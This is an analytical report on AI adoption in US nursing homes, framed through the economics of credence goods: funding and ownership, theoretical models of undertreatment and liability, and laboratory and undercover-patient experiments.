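# Deploying AI in care when recipients cannot judge its quality

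## Why care recipients cannot judge quality, and where AI enters

Nursing homes care for people who can no longer manage alone, most of them old and many with dementia. In July 2025, about 1.24 million people in the United States lived in 14,742 federally certified homes, according to *A Look at Nursing Facility Characteristics in 2025* (2025), a data note from the health policy research organisation KFF. Residents often cannot tell whether their care is good, and for most of them a public programme is the main payer. A home that needs to save money can therefore lower quality without losing residents. Homes have begun to use artificial intelligence to watch residents, write up their care and plan shifts, and much of this could make care cheaper.

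In an invented case, a woman of 86 with dementia lives in a home where an aide checks on her four times a night, changes wet sheets, and turns her to prevent pressure sores (wounds that come from lying too long in one position). To save wages, the home cuts the checks to two. She may lie wet for longer, or fall and wait on the floor, but by morning she can't tell anyone what happened. Her daughter visits on Sunday afternoons and finds her dressed, in a clean room. If she develops a pressure sore, the staff explain that skin gets fragile at this age, and they may well be right. The payer receives a bill for thirty days of care and has no reason to query it, since she was there for thirty days. An inspector comes in the daytime and reads the charts, which still show four checks a night if the aide has initialled all four boxes out of habit.

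Residents can also get sores and fall under good care, so one bad outcome is weak evidence of poor care. To trace these outcomes to the missing checks, someone would have to count them across many residents and know how frail each resident was to begin with.

### Credence goods and three ways to cheat

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. She can judge a search good before paying and an experience good after using it, but often can't judge a credence good even then. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a review of research on such markets, credits the idea to a 1973 paper by Darby and Karni and gives doctors, lawyers and car mechanics as examples of sellers. A nursing home sells all three kinds of good together. The size of a bedroom is a search good, the food is an experience good, and the 2 a.m. check on a resident is a credence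 good. A family on a tour can judge the lobby and perhaps the lunch, but not the 2 a.m. check, so a home attracts residents by spending on the things families can see.

The seller of a credence good can cheat in three ways, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer illustrate with a leaking car cooler:

- Undertreatment is giving less than the buyer needs. The mechanic replaces a gasket, and within days the cooler leaks again.
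- Overtreatment is giving more, or something costlier, than she needs: a new cooler where a gasket would have done.
- Overcharging is billing for more than the seller provided. The invoice lists a new cooler and the car has a new gasket.

The halved night checks are an example of undertreatment. A home overtreats a patient when it gives her therapy she doesn't need, and overcharges when it bills for an hour of therapy but provides only twenty minutes.

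Care differs from the cooler example in two ways. First, a gasket either holds or fails, but two night checks provide some of the benefit of four. Undertreatment in a care home is therefore a matter of degree, and the service may never visibly fail. Second, the car's owner chooses the mechanic, pays him and drives the car afterwards, whereas in a nursing home one party often chooses the care, another pays for it and a third lives with the result.

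### The nursing home as a business

Most nursing homes run two businesses in one building. One is short rehabilitation after a hospital stay, such as for a stroke or a hip replacement. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, covers up to 100 days of this. It pays in full for the first 20 days, and from day 21 the patient owes $217 a day. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports in *Skilled nursing facility services* (2026), a chapter of its yearly report, that 3.6% of stays ended on day 20, compared with 2.5% on day 19 and 2.6% on day 21. Some patients evidently respond to the price, which they can see.

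The other business is long-term custodial care: washing, dressing, feeding and watching over people who live in the home. Medicare does not generally cover it. Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes and few assets, pays for most of it. KFF lists Medicaid as the main payer for 63% of residents and Medicare for 14%, so public programmes are the main payers for roughly three in four. Families still bear much of the cost, with out-of-pocket payments making up 37% of spending on long-term institutional care in 2023.

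The two businesses differ sharply in profit. According to MedPAC, homes earned a 24% margin in 2024 on patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, unlike private Medicare Advantage plans. They lost 2.3% on everything else combined, and their overall margin was 2.1%. Managers therefore have good reason to court short-stay patients and to look for savings on long-stay residents, who are also the least able to complain.

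How poor the homes are financially is disputed. Many owners set up one company to run the home and another to hold the building, so the home pays rent to its own owners. A company that shares owners with the home and sells it property, management or supplies is called a related party. MedPAC notes that splitting the business this way may protect owners from lawsuits, raise capital or move profit out of the home's accounts, and that reported margins may therefore be too low. About 73% of homes are for-profit, 20% nonprofit and 7% government-owned. About 32% belong to no chain, according to *Fast Facts* from AHCA/NCAL, the industry's trade association. Private equity funds, which usually buy companies with borrowed money and plan to resell them within years, hold about 5% of homes according to estimates cited by MedPAC, though the research behind those estimates found gaps and errors in the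 ownership data. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, told homes to confirm their ownership details by March 2025, but it kept extending the deadline and suspended it indefinitely in December 2025.

A nursing home can save quickly on wages. KFF reports that residents receive an average of 3.85 hours of nursing care a day, 2.3 of them from aides. The median home has 100 beds and the median occupancy rate is 83%, so suppose a home has 83 residents and a night check takes five minutes. Dropping two checks per resident frees nearly 14 aide-hours a night. At the median aide's wage of $20.67 an hour, reported in The Gilmer Mirror's *Nursing Home Beds Are Becoming More Scarce* (2026), the home saves about $104,000 a year. The five minutes is a guess, but the order of magnitude is probably right, and a saving of that size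 is tempting for a business with a 2% margin.

### Why residents seldom choose well or leave

In an ordinary market, the daughter would move her mother somewhere better, and the risk of losing residents would push the home to provide good care. MedPAC found that 88% of Medicare beneficiaries lived in a county with at least three facilities in 2024, but families often have to choose within days, while a hospital waits to discharge the patient, and they want a place near enough to visit. The resident may no longer be able to weigh the options herself. Moving her later means taking a confused person away from the few people she knows because the family suspects poor care, and the next home may be no better.

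A home must also have an empty bed. *Nursing Home Beds Are Becoming More Scarce* (Span, 2026), a KFF Health News column, describes a nonprofit home in the South Bronx that has admitted nobody since December 2024 and has cut its available beds from 120 to 53. The health policy researcher David Grabowski and his co-authors found that national capacity fell 5% between 2019 and 2024. The occupancy rate of about 80% can overstate how much room is left, because it counts all licensed beds and a home can only fill those it can staff. The version of the column printed in The Gilmer Mirror cites a 2024 report by the trade association in which almost half of homes were limiting admissions and 57% had waiting lists. The association has an interest in showing a shortage, since it lobbies for higher Medicaid rates. MedPAC's figures also suggest a shortage, though a less severe one, with a quarter of homes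 more than 91% full.

Sam Brooks, of an advocacy group for residents, offers Span another explanation for the closures. He says the quality of nursing homes is so low that people "avoid them like the plague." If he is right, buyers know something about quality. But a low opinion of nursing homes in general doesn't help a family tell a good one from a bad one, and most people who still move in have no alternative.

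Assisted living facilities serve people who need less nursing, providing a room, meals and help with daily tasks, generally without round-the-clock skilled nursing. Nursing homes must follow extensive federal rules, whereas states license and regulate assisted living under their own rules. *Assisted Living Facilities* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found no single definition of the term. GAO also could not fully count what federal programmes spend on assisted living, because claims data do not identify the facilities consistently. About 82% of the facilities are for-profit. Most residents pay for their care themselves, and median monthly costs in 2025 ranged from about $4,200 in Alabama to over $12,000 in Hawaii. Families who pay these bills have a stronger motive to watch quality than a distant government programme does. But they have less information than they would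 have about a nursing home, because assisted living has no equivalent of the federal inspections and staffing figures.

### Who can observe what

The table sets out what each party to a nursing home's care can ordinarily see.

| Party | Can observe | Usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Kindness, food, pain, the wait after ringing the bell | What care she needed; anything she slept through or has forgotten |
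| Family | Her room, mood and weight; the staff on duty at visiting time | Nights; how other residents fare |
| Care staff | The care itself, including what they skip | The home's finances; how other homes do |
| Provider | Rosters, payroll, charts, incident reports | Checks that staff record but do not make |
| Owner | Costs, occupancy, profit, public ratings | Daily care, unless the owner asks |
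| Payer | Bills, hospital admissions, the home's own assessments | What happened on a given day |
| Regulator | Charts, complaints, staffing data, whatever inspectors find | Most of the time between visits |
| AI vendor | Alerts, response times and usage across all its customers | Whether residents are better off |

The night aide knows most about the missing checks and has little reason to write them down. Inspectors do find serious problems. KFF found that 27% of homes had at least one citation for actual harm or immediate jeopardy to a resident. Payers know less than inspectors. MedPAC points out that homes must report many quality measures but none on patients' own experience. It also notes that homes supply the data on how well patients can function, which help to set the homes' payment.

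### What AI does in care, and how common it is

AI enters this arrangement in several roles. Scheduling software forecasts how many aides a shift needs. Sensors and cameras monitor residents for falls or for leaving their beds. Documentation tools draft the notes that inspectors and payers later read, and chatbots and companion robots talk with residents. Insurers and public programmes use algorithms to help decide how much care they will pay for. In a letter to the federal health department, AHCA/NCAL (2026) listed sensors, decision support, electronic nursing notes, scheduling and claims processing among its members' digital tools, not all of which involve AI. According to a technology specialist cited in Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Homes Lag Other Health Care Settings in AI Adoption* (2025), most of the AI in nursing homes arrives as a feature of systems they already have, such as fall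 detection or billing. The article also describes admissions software, used at more than 1,500 facilities, that flags a patient's clinical risks before she arrives. A home could use such a warning to prepare for the patient or to refuse her admission.

Adoption figures are rough. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector* (Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues, 2025) uses a Census Bureau survey that asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. Among nursing and residential care facilities, the share rose from 3.1% in 2023 to 4.5% in 2025. The Bureau later asked about AI in any business function, which captures far more use, so the older and newer figures are not directly comparable. Under the broader question, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses reported using AI in early autumn 2026, against 24.6% of all employers,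 according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. It puts the rate among nursing homes and other residential facilities at roughly half that of ambulatory care, the category that includes doctors' offices. If ambulatory care is near the sector average, the residential rate would be in the mid-teens. The survey counts businesses, so a home whose manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one with an AI sensor in every bedroom, and a manager may not know that the home's fall detector contains AI.

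LeadingAge's *AI Literacy Is Rising Across Aging Services* reports a July 2026 survey of just over 100 people at nonprofit care organisations. The share who said their organisation had staff with meaningful AI skills rose from 13% to 55% in a year. Respondents expected AI to help most with operational efficiency and ranked resident-facing uses lower. More than 80% set measures of success before adopting a technology, but only 43% regularly check them afterwards, so many providers do not know whether their technology worked. The survey covered only nonprofits, which are a minority of the industry. Nearly half of US adults, meanwhile, cannot say whether AI has played a part in their care, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026).

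Suppose the home in the invented case halves its night checks and puts a sensor under each mattress. In one version, the sensor detects within seconds that the woman is getting up, an aide comes, and she sleeps better because nobody wakes her needlessly. In another, the alarm goes off on a shift with two fewer aides, and the sensor cannot detect that she is wet or thirsty. The home saves the same amount on wages in both versions, and her daughter sees the same clean room on Sunday. When AI makes care cheaper, does the recipient benefit, or is she worse off in ways nobody can see?

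### Natural experiments and evidence from before AI

Comparing homes that cut costs with homes that don't will not settle this, because their residents differ from the start. A home with more deaths may have taken in sicker people. Assigning people to homes at random would solve the problem, but hardly anyone would accept it. A natural experiment instead uses an outside event or rule that approximates random assignment, such as a law that takes effect in one state but not in its neighbour. If outcomes in the two states would otherwise have changed in the same way, a later difference between them is probably due to the law. The researcher has to argue that the event affected residents only through the change under study, and the result strictly applies only to people for whom the event brought about that change.

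Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, applied this kind of reasoning to private equity buyouts and estimated that they raised mortality among affected patients by 11%. The patient data in their working paper run from 2005 to 2017, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). Like most research on nursing home ownership, the study predates the present use of AI and applies to it only by analogy. In both cases, a provider under pressure to save money changes care in ways the payer can't see. The analogy is weakest where a machine takes over part of the work, because an owner who cuts aide hours may replace them with nothing, while a sensor does some of what the aide did. Software also tends to record what it detected and when somebody came, which paper charts never did reliably. But the provider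 and the vendor hold those records, and unless a contract or rule obliges them to share them, families, payers and inspectors are no better informed than before.

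## What economic theory predicts when buyers cannot judge quality

Five arguments, published between 1963 and 1997, cover most of what economic theory predicts about a nursing home owner who can halve the night checks without losing residents. They point to different remedies, largely because each focuses on a different person: the doctor, the customer, the donor, the employee or the owner.

### Arrow on trust

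Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, asked why medicine differed so much from an ordinary market. Doctors hardly advertised or competed on price, the public expected them to give advice without regard to their own income, and for-profit hospitals had only about 3% of hospital beds in 1958. Arrow attributed these differences to uncertainty. A sick person doesn't know whether treatment will work, has seldom had the illness before, and knows far less than the doctor about what each option would do. She is paying the doctor for this information, but she can't judge its value without already having it.

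A patient with ideal insurance wouldn't need to judge her care, because she would pay according to how well she recovered and an insurer would carry the risk of failure. Nobody sells such a policy, so she needs some other assurance that the doctor is using his knowledge for her benefit. Arrow argued that professional ethics, licensing and nonprofit hospitals arose to provide it. In his account, the doctor's duty to provide the best care is part of what the patient buys, even though she can't inspect it. He wrote that "the very word, 'profit,' is a signal that denies the trust relations," so a doctor who visibly chased income would undermine her confidence in that duty.

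Arrow called the paper exploratory. He inferred the purpose of these institutions from their existence, which is weak evidence that they worked, and he reported a colleague's objection that a licence guarantees training rather than continued good performance. Long-term care also has fewer of the institutions he described, since most homes are for-profit and a manager decides how many residents each aide must look after.

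### Darby and Karni on fraud

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) considers a seller restrained only by the chance that customers will go elsewhere. Each unneeded service adds profit but makes the customer more likely to leave. A seller who cares only about money adds services until the expected loss of business from one more would equal the profit from it. He therefore cheats more when customers can hardly leave, as is the case for residents with dementia.

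The type of cheating depends on how busy the seller is. Darby and Karni linked idle capacity to overtreatment, and excess demand to charging for work the seller has not done, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), which brought separate models of such markets into one framework. A nursing home with idle therapists and too few aides has an incentive both to give unnecessary therapy and to bill for aides' work that was never done.

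Dulleck and Kerschbamer also cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but fraud may not explain all of it, because doctors' families may be healthier or more wary of surgery.

### Hansmann on nonprofits

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann used the term "contract failure" in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) to describe cases where buyers cannot check that they got what they paid for, so a contract gives them little protection. He proposed the nonprofit as an answer, since it may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control it. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built on this definition to ask why a founder would give up the right to profits. One reason is that a care home manager who can't keep the money saved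 by skipping checks has less to gain from skipping them, and buyers who understand this may prefer her home. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* illustrates Hansmann's idea with famine relief abroad and nursing care.

In a 1981 reply to a critic, Hansmann wrote that contract failure matters much less for nonprofits funded by sales, such as nursing homes and summer camps, than for those funded by donations. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* goes further and would apply the idea only to donors. Customers at least experience the service, whereas donors to famine relief never meet the people their money feeds. But Medicaid buys care for other people and never observes it, so it is more like a famine donor than a parent who can ask a child about summer camp. Contract failure may therefore be a bigger problem in publicly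 funded dementia care than Hansmann suggested.

A nonprofit that cannot distribute profits can still pay its executives well, and it can cut night checks to stay solvent. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to comparing how much nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. The objection has some force, because a manager weighs her own gain against her own risk, and a nonprofit manager may have less of both. Nonprofits also run only about a fifth of nursing homes, and one would expect a larger share if buyers had great faith in them. Theory gives some reason to expect less undertreatment from nonprofits, but not enough to leave them unmonitored.

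### Holmström and Milgrom on measured work

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned from owners to employees. Their employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. An aide, for example, both gives care and charts it. If the home pays a bonus for complete charts, she will chart more, and the time may come out of the care. With one measured task (task 1) and one task that nobody can measure (task 2), the best bonus is:

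α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

- α₁ is the bonus per unit of measured work.
- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on task 1 and on task 2.
- C₁₂ is how much more burdensome one task becomes when the employee does more of the other. It is positive when they compete for the same hours.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as she does more of it.
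- r is her dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the amount of random error in the measurement.

The denominator is always positive, so a bonus is worth paying only if the numerator is positive too. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that a worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an hour of charting displaces an hour of checks, so the ratio is 1, and an hour of charting is worth 2 while an hour of checks is worth 5. The numerator is then 2 − 5 = −3, and any reward for charting does harm. A flat wage is better, provided that staff do some decent work without a bonus, as Holmström and Milgrom assumed.

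The formula also helps explain metric gaming and suggests a limit to what better sensors can do. A system that logs every alarm response to the second reduces σ₁² to almost nothing, but σ₁² appears only in the denominator. If answering alarms pulls aides away from washing and turning residents, and that work is worth more, then rewarding fast responses is a bad idea however precisely the system measures them. The home would do better to measure the neglected work.

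### Hart, Shleifer and Vishny on owners

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. Prisons were their main example. No contract can specify everything that matters about a prison, so whoever runs it has some freedom. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e) in ways the contract doesn't cover. The socially best amount of cost-cutting satisfies:

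c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

Here c′(e) is the money that the next unit of effort saves, b′(e) is the value of the quality it destroys, and 1 is the cost of the effort itself. A private owner keeps the savings and doesn't bear the loss of quality, so she stops at a different point:

c′(e) = 1

When buyers cannot judge quality, the owner's profit calculation leaves out the harm that cost cutting does to residents. Each further cut saves less, but she keeps cutting as long as the saving exceeds her own costs, even when the harm to residents is greater than her gain. Suppose a new night roster costs 10 to plan, saves 25, and makes residents worse off by 20. The owner gains 15, but she and the residents together lose 5.

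The manager can also put effort *i* into improving quality, which is worth β(i). The socially best amount satisfies β′(i) = 1. But a contractor must negotiate a higher price with the government to profit from an improvement, and in the model she gets half of its value. She therefore invests too little, stopping where ½β′(i) = 1. A public manager has weak incentives to cut costs or improve quality, because she needs the government's approval and gets only part of the reward. Private ownership therefore looks worst where cost-cutting badly damages quality, contracts don't cover the damage, and innovation matters little. Long-term dementia care probably meets the first two conditions. AI might weaken the third, since a good monitoring system could be a valuable improvement.

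Public payment rates seldom rise when one nursing home improves its night-time care, so the owner may get much less than half the value of the improvement. The owner therefore has good reason to buy AI that saves labour before AI that improves care in ways outsiders cannot see. The LeadingAge survey suggests that nonprofit managers may also be inclined to put labour savings first.

### The credence goods game in numbers

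Dulleck and Kerschbamer model a market simple enough to solve. A buyer knows she has a problem, but not whether it is big or small. The seller posts one price for a cheap treatment and another for an expensive one. She decides whether to come in before the seller diagnoses, treats and charges her. The expensive treatment solves both kinds of problem, but the cheap one solves only small problems. The only failure she discovers is getting the cheap treatment for a big problem.

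*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) sets values for a laboratory version of this market. Half of buyers have a big problem, which costs the seller 6 to treat, and half have a small one, which costs 2. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. A buyer who stays away gets an outside option of 1.6. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses the same values to derive predictions for four competing sellers who charge whole-number prices and earn nothing if no buyer comes. Honest treatment costs 4 on average, so it creates 10 − 4 = 6 per buyer.

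With no rules, the seller can give everyone the cheap treatment and charge the price of the expensive one, which saves him 4 on each big problem. A buyer who expects this sees an even chance of a cure, so a visit is worth 5 to her before she pays. She needs to keep at least 1.6, so she will pay at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. At a price of 3, the seller earns 1 and the buyer gains 2 on average, for a total of 3, half of what honest treatment would create. Buyers with small problems gain 7, while those with big problems lose 3.

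The seller can't solve this by promising honesty at a higher price, because he would still save 4 by breaking the promise once the buyer has come in, and she knows it. In the 2011 version, sellers get 1.6 if they don't trade, so a lone seller would rather close than earn 1, and the market disappears. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that even the poor result at a price of 3 requires the buyer to know that she got some treatment. If she can't tell, the seller provides none. A night check on a sleeping resident is close to this case, because the resident can't easily tell whether it happened.

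In the game, a seller loses sales when buyers distrust him, because they can stay away, but someone who needs constant care often can't. If her payoff from staying away falls from 1.6 to zero, she will accept a price of up to 5 for the same poor treatment, and a seller with no competitors can charge that much.

### What verifiability and liability change

Verifiability means that the seller can charge only for the treatment he gave. He can still give the wrong one, and he will if it earns him more. He loses that incentive if both treatments have the same markup (price minus cost). At prices of 3 and 7, he earns 1 on either treatment, and the buyer gets 5 on average. If he made the expensive treatment more profitable, buyers would expect him always to give it, and the best such offer would leave them 3. If he made the cheap treatment more profitable, they would get 2. Buyers therefore choose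 sellers who set equal markups.

Liability means the seller must solve the problem. He may still claim that every problem is big and charge the higher price, but buyers expect this and look only at that price. Competition brings the higher price down to 5. He gives the expensive treatment only to those who need it, because giving it to anyone else would cost him 4 and bring in nothing.

| Rule | Price | Treatment | Buyer gets | Seller gets | Total |
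|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Cheap for everyone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Verifiability | 3 or 7 | The right one | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Liability | 5 | The right one | 5 | 1 | 6 |

In theory, liability and verifiability work equally well. In laboratory experiments, liability helped a great deal and verifiability hardly at all, partly because few sellers posted equal markups. Even in theory, equal markups only make the seller indifferent between the treatments, and the model assumes that an indifferent seller is honest. If one markup rises slightly above the other, he gives everybody the more profitable treatment.

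Nursing homes mostly work under a weaker arrangement than either. They receive a flat daily rate, which resembles the single price under liability. But without effective liability, a home earns the same for two night checks as for four. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggested a similar explanation for complaints about health maintenance organisations, American insurers that provide care for a fixed fee. A fixed fee works if the organisation is liable for giving too little care, but these organisations had sought, and sometimes obtained, relief from liability.

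Full liability is hard to impose on care because treatment can fail by chance, as the paper points out, and a court can't measure pain. If a home had to pay for every pressure sore, including those that develop under good care, it would have a reason to turn frail people away. Verifiability looks more practical. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's examples include a mechanic who hands over the broken part and a car restorer who photographs each step. A sensor log of night visits would be similar evidence that an aide came, but it wouldn't show whether the resident needed more.

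### When AI makes the cheap treatment cheaper

The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the cheap treatment from 2 to 1, while a public payer keeps prices at 3 and 7. Verifiability holds, so the provider can't bill for the expensive treatment without providing it. The provider still earns 7 − 6 = 1 on the expensive treatment, but its profit on the cheap one rises from 3 − 2 = 1 to 3 − 1 = 2. It therefore gains 1 each time it undertreats someone with a big problem, where before AI it gained nothing.

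The recipient of care is usually not the payer, so the table separates the two. All figures are averages per recipient, and the total is the recipient's benefit plus the provider's profit, minus the payment.

| Situation | Recipient's benefit | Payer pays | Provider's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, honest care | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| With AI, honest care | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| With AI, cheap treatment for everyone | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
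| As above, but it now solves big problems too | 10 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

If the provider stays honest, AI raises the total from 6 to 6.5. But the provider earns 2 instead of 1.5 if it gives everyone the cheap treatment, which lowers the total to 4. The recipient then loses half of her benefit, while the payer's bill drops from 5 to 3, which may look like a successful saving. Under a flat daily rate without liability, the provider had a reason to undertreat even before AI, and AI increases what it saves on each person with a big problem from 4 to 5.

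In the last row, AI also makes the cheap treatment work for big problems, so giving it to everyone becomes the right thing to do, and the total rises to 9. The payer and the provider have the same figures in the last two rows, and the provider makes the same choice in both. Their accounts can't show whether AI has improved care or made it worse, so somebody has to measure what happened to the recipients.

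In practice, the cheap treatment will often solve some big problems but not all. If it solves a share *q* of them, it creates an average gain of 10*q* − 1 per person with a big problem, compared with 10 − 6 = 4 for the expensive treatment, so it creates more value once *q* exceeds one half. An economist who adds up everyone's gains would therefore approve of an AI system that solved 60% of big problems. The other 40% of people with big problems would get nothing, and since they weren't paying, the savings would go to somebody else. Whether such a system "works" depends on whether it is judged by the total gain or by what the recipient gets.

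When the cheap treatment's cost falls, liability at a flat price of 5 still protects recipients, because the provider must solve big problems regardless, and its profit rises to 1.5. Under verifiability, the payer has to adjust prices. Lowering the cheap treatment's price from 3 to 2 makes both markups 1 again, but the payer needs to know that the cost fell, and probably only the provider and its vendor know. The provider could also hide the saving by paying a related party more for the software.

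### What may restrain sellers

Real sellers often behave better than the game predicts, and economists have several explanations, most obviously reputation and repeat purchase. A mechanic who wants a customer back next year has a reason to fix her car properly. These incentives depend on the customer noticing a failure and being able to go elsewhere. A long-stay resident in effect buys care again every day, but she may forget what happened last night, and moving is hard. Hospitals and insurers are better placed because they deal with the same homes repeatedly and could notice which ones send patients back with sores, though they learn less about residents who never leave the home.

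Dulleck and Kerschbamer also mention work on "bad reputation", in which sellers' concern for their reputation makes the market worse. A mechanic who doesn't want to look greedy may withhold an expensive repair from a customer who needs it. Similarly, a care home that wants few recorded falls might discourage residents from walking.

Competition changes prices more than it changes honesty. Under verifiability, a lone seller would charge 6 and 10, whereas competing sellers mostly charge 3 and 7, and both treat buyers properly. Dulleck and colleagues predicted that, with no rules, competition would bring trade back but realise less than a seventh of the possible gains, because sellers would still undertreat. When a public programme fixes the price, competition can't lower it for recipients, and a home with a waiting list hardly has to compete. A seller with market power may treat its customers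 unequally. In one version of Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the seller diagnoses some groups honestly and gives others the same treatment whatever they need. A home could similarly take more care over profitable short-stay patients than over long-stay residents.

Conscience may matter most at night, when nobody is checking. Suppose a manager minds each case of undertreatment as much as losing a sum *g*. Under equal markups, she stays honest even if *g* is tiny, but once AI cuts the cheap treatment's cost, *g* must exceed 1. Under a flat rate without liability, *g* must exceed 4 before AI and 5 afterwards, so a manager who would have resisted a saving of 4 may give in to one of 5. Dulleck and Kerschbamer thought that a doctor's oath might replace formal liability reasonably well for an individual, but not for a profit-seeking institution.

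Software weakens this restraint most directly. An aide who finds wet sheets will usually change them, even though nobody pays her by the sheet. If a program schedules half as many visits, wet sheets can go unnoticed, and the manager who bought the program never meets the resident. Arrow's professional norms also lose force, because they bind people such as nurses, who can refuse an unsafe order and can lose their licence for neglect. A program has no licence, and its vendor sells to the home rather than the resident, so the vendor can build an excellent reputation by cutting the home's wage bill.

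Software can strengthen other restraints. Its logs make visits easier to verify, and its owner can write down its goal. In Erlei's analysis, buyers can see that an AI seller maximises the combined payoff of buyer and seller. Treating a big problem properly creates a combined payoff of 10 − 6 = 4, while undertreating it creates −2, so this seller never undertreats, even without rules. Competition would bring its price to 5, and buyers would get 5, as they do under liability. An AI seller that aimed for equal payoffs would charge 6 for a small treatment and 8 for a big one, leaving each side 3 on average, so it would lose its customers to the seller that maximises the combined payoff.

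That prediction depends on the buyer being able to see and believe the objective. Disclosure would also have to cover the whole arrangement, because a home could run a program designed to serve residents well on a shift with too few aides to respond to it.

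## Experiments with human and AI sellers of expert services

Economists have run market games with students, with adults recruited online and, more recently, with AI models as sellers. The experimenter assigns each buyer's problem and so knows exactly which sellers cheated, whereas in a care home nobody can count how often a resident got too few night checks, because nobody knows for certain how many she needed. The experimenter can also add one rule and leave everything else unchanged, so a large difference in results must come from that rule.

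### Liability and verifiability in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues paid 936 undergraduates to play the game with big and small problems. Each group had four sellers and four buyers, who played 16 rounds and earned €14 each on average. The experimenters tested all 16 combinations of having or not having four conditions: liability, verifiability, competition (each buyer could choose among four sellers instead of facing one) and reputation (buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before). The table shows the eight combinations without reputation. Its last column gives the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

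| Sellers per buyer | Rule | Buyers who traded | Big problems undertreated | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| One | Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| One | Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| One | Both | 82% | Impossible | 81% |
| Four | None | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Four | Verifiability | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Four | Liability | 99% | Impossible | 92% |
| Four | Both | 98% | Impossible | 88% |

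Undertreatment harmed buyers most. With one seller per buyer, sellers overtreated in at most 6% of cases. They overcharged in 88% of cases with no rules and 75% under liability, but this cost buyers little because the two prices were usually close together. Without liability, buyers earned about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

Verifiability had so little effect partly because it relies on equal markups for both treatments, and only about 4% of sellers' offers had them. Sellers most often chose prices of 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices probably looked fair, because they give the buyer and the seller 3 each on average if the seller is honest. But the seller earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, which is a reason to undertreat.

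Sellers who posted equal markups still overtreated 40% of the time. At the most common equal-markup prices, 4 and 8, the seller gains 2 from either treatment. A buyer with a small problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment but only 2 from the expensive one. Dulleck and colleagues argue that some sellers disliked earning less than the buyer and overtreated to equalize the gains, since it cost them nothing. The outcome depends on such feelings under verifiability, but mostly not under liability.

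The experiment enforced liability perfectly, because the software didn't let sellers undertreat. It therefore shows how well a market works when undertreatment is impossible, but it is much weaker evidence about liability that depends on a lawsuit, which a family might file two years later and lose. Verifiability is also slightly more useful than it is usually judged to be. When sellers competed, it raised the gains achieved from 13% to 34%, and to 46% if buyers could also recognise sellers.

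With no other rule and one seller per buyer, reputation raised trade from 45% to 63%, but undertreatment stayed about the same (53% and 56%). Buyers trusted sellers more even though sellers were no more honest, so the extra trade mainly benefited sellers. Buyers did react when they noticed bad treatment. After a sufficient treatment, 57% traded in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment. But even a dishonest seller cures a small problem, so a buyer who had one learned nothing about the seller's honesty. Each buyer also knew only her own history, so we can't infer from the experiment what public ratings would do.

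In the market with no rules or competition, 27% of sellers treated every buyer properly for all 16 rounds, while 13 of 48 gave every buyer the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. A manager's character evidently matters, though an experiment with €14 at stake is a weak test of it.

### Undercover patients

Researchers can take this approach outside the laboratory by sending practitioners patients whose condition the researchers already know. In *Health services as credence goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists. More than a quarter recommended treatment. Dentists with free capacity did so more often, which fits the link Darby and Karni drew between idle capacity and overtreatment.

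In *Quality and accountability in health care delivery*, Das, Holla and colleagues (2016) sent actors with scripted symptoms to primary care providers in rural India. Most private providers had no medical qualification, yet they recommended the correct treatment about as often as public clinics did. Doctors who worked in both sectors gave better care in their private practices, so lack of knowledge can't explain their worse care in the public clinics. Providers who charged more gave the correct treatment more often, but also gave more unnecessary treatment.

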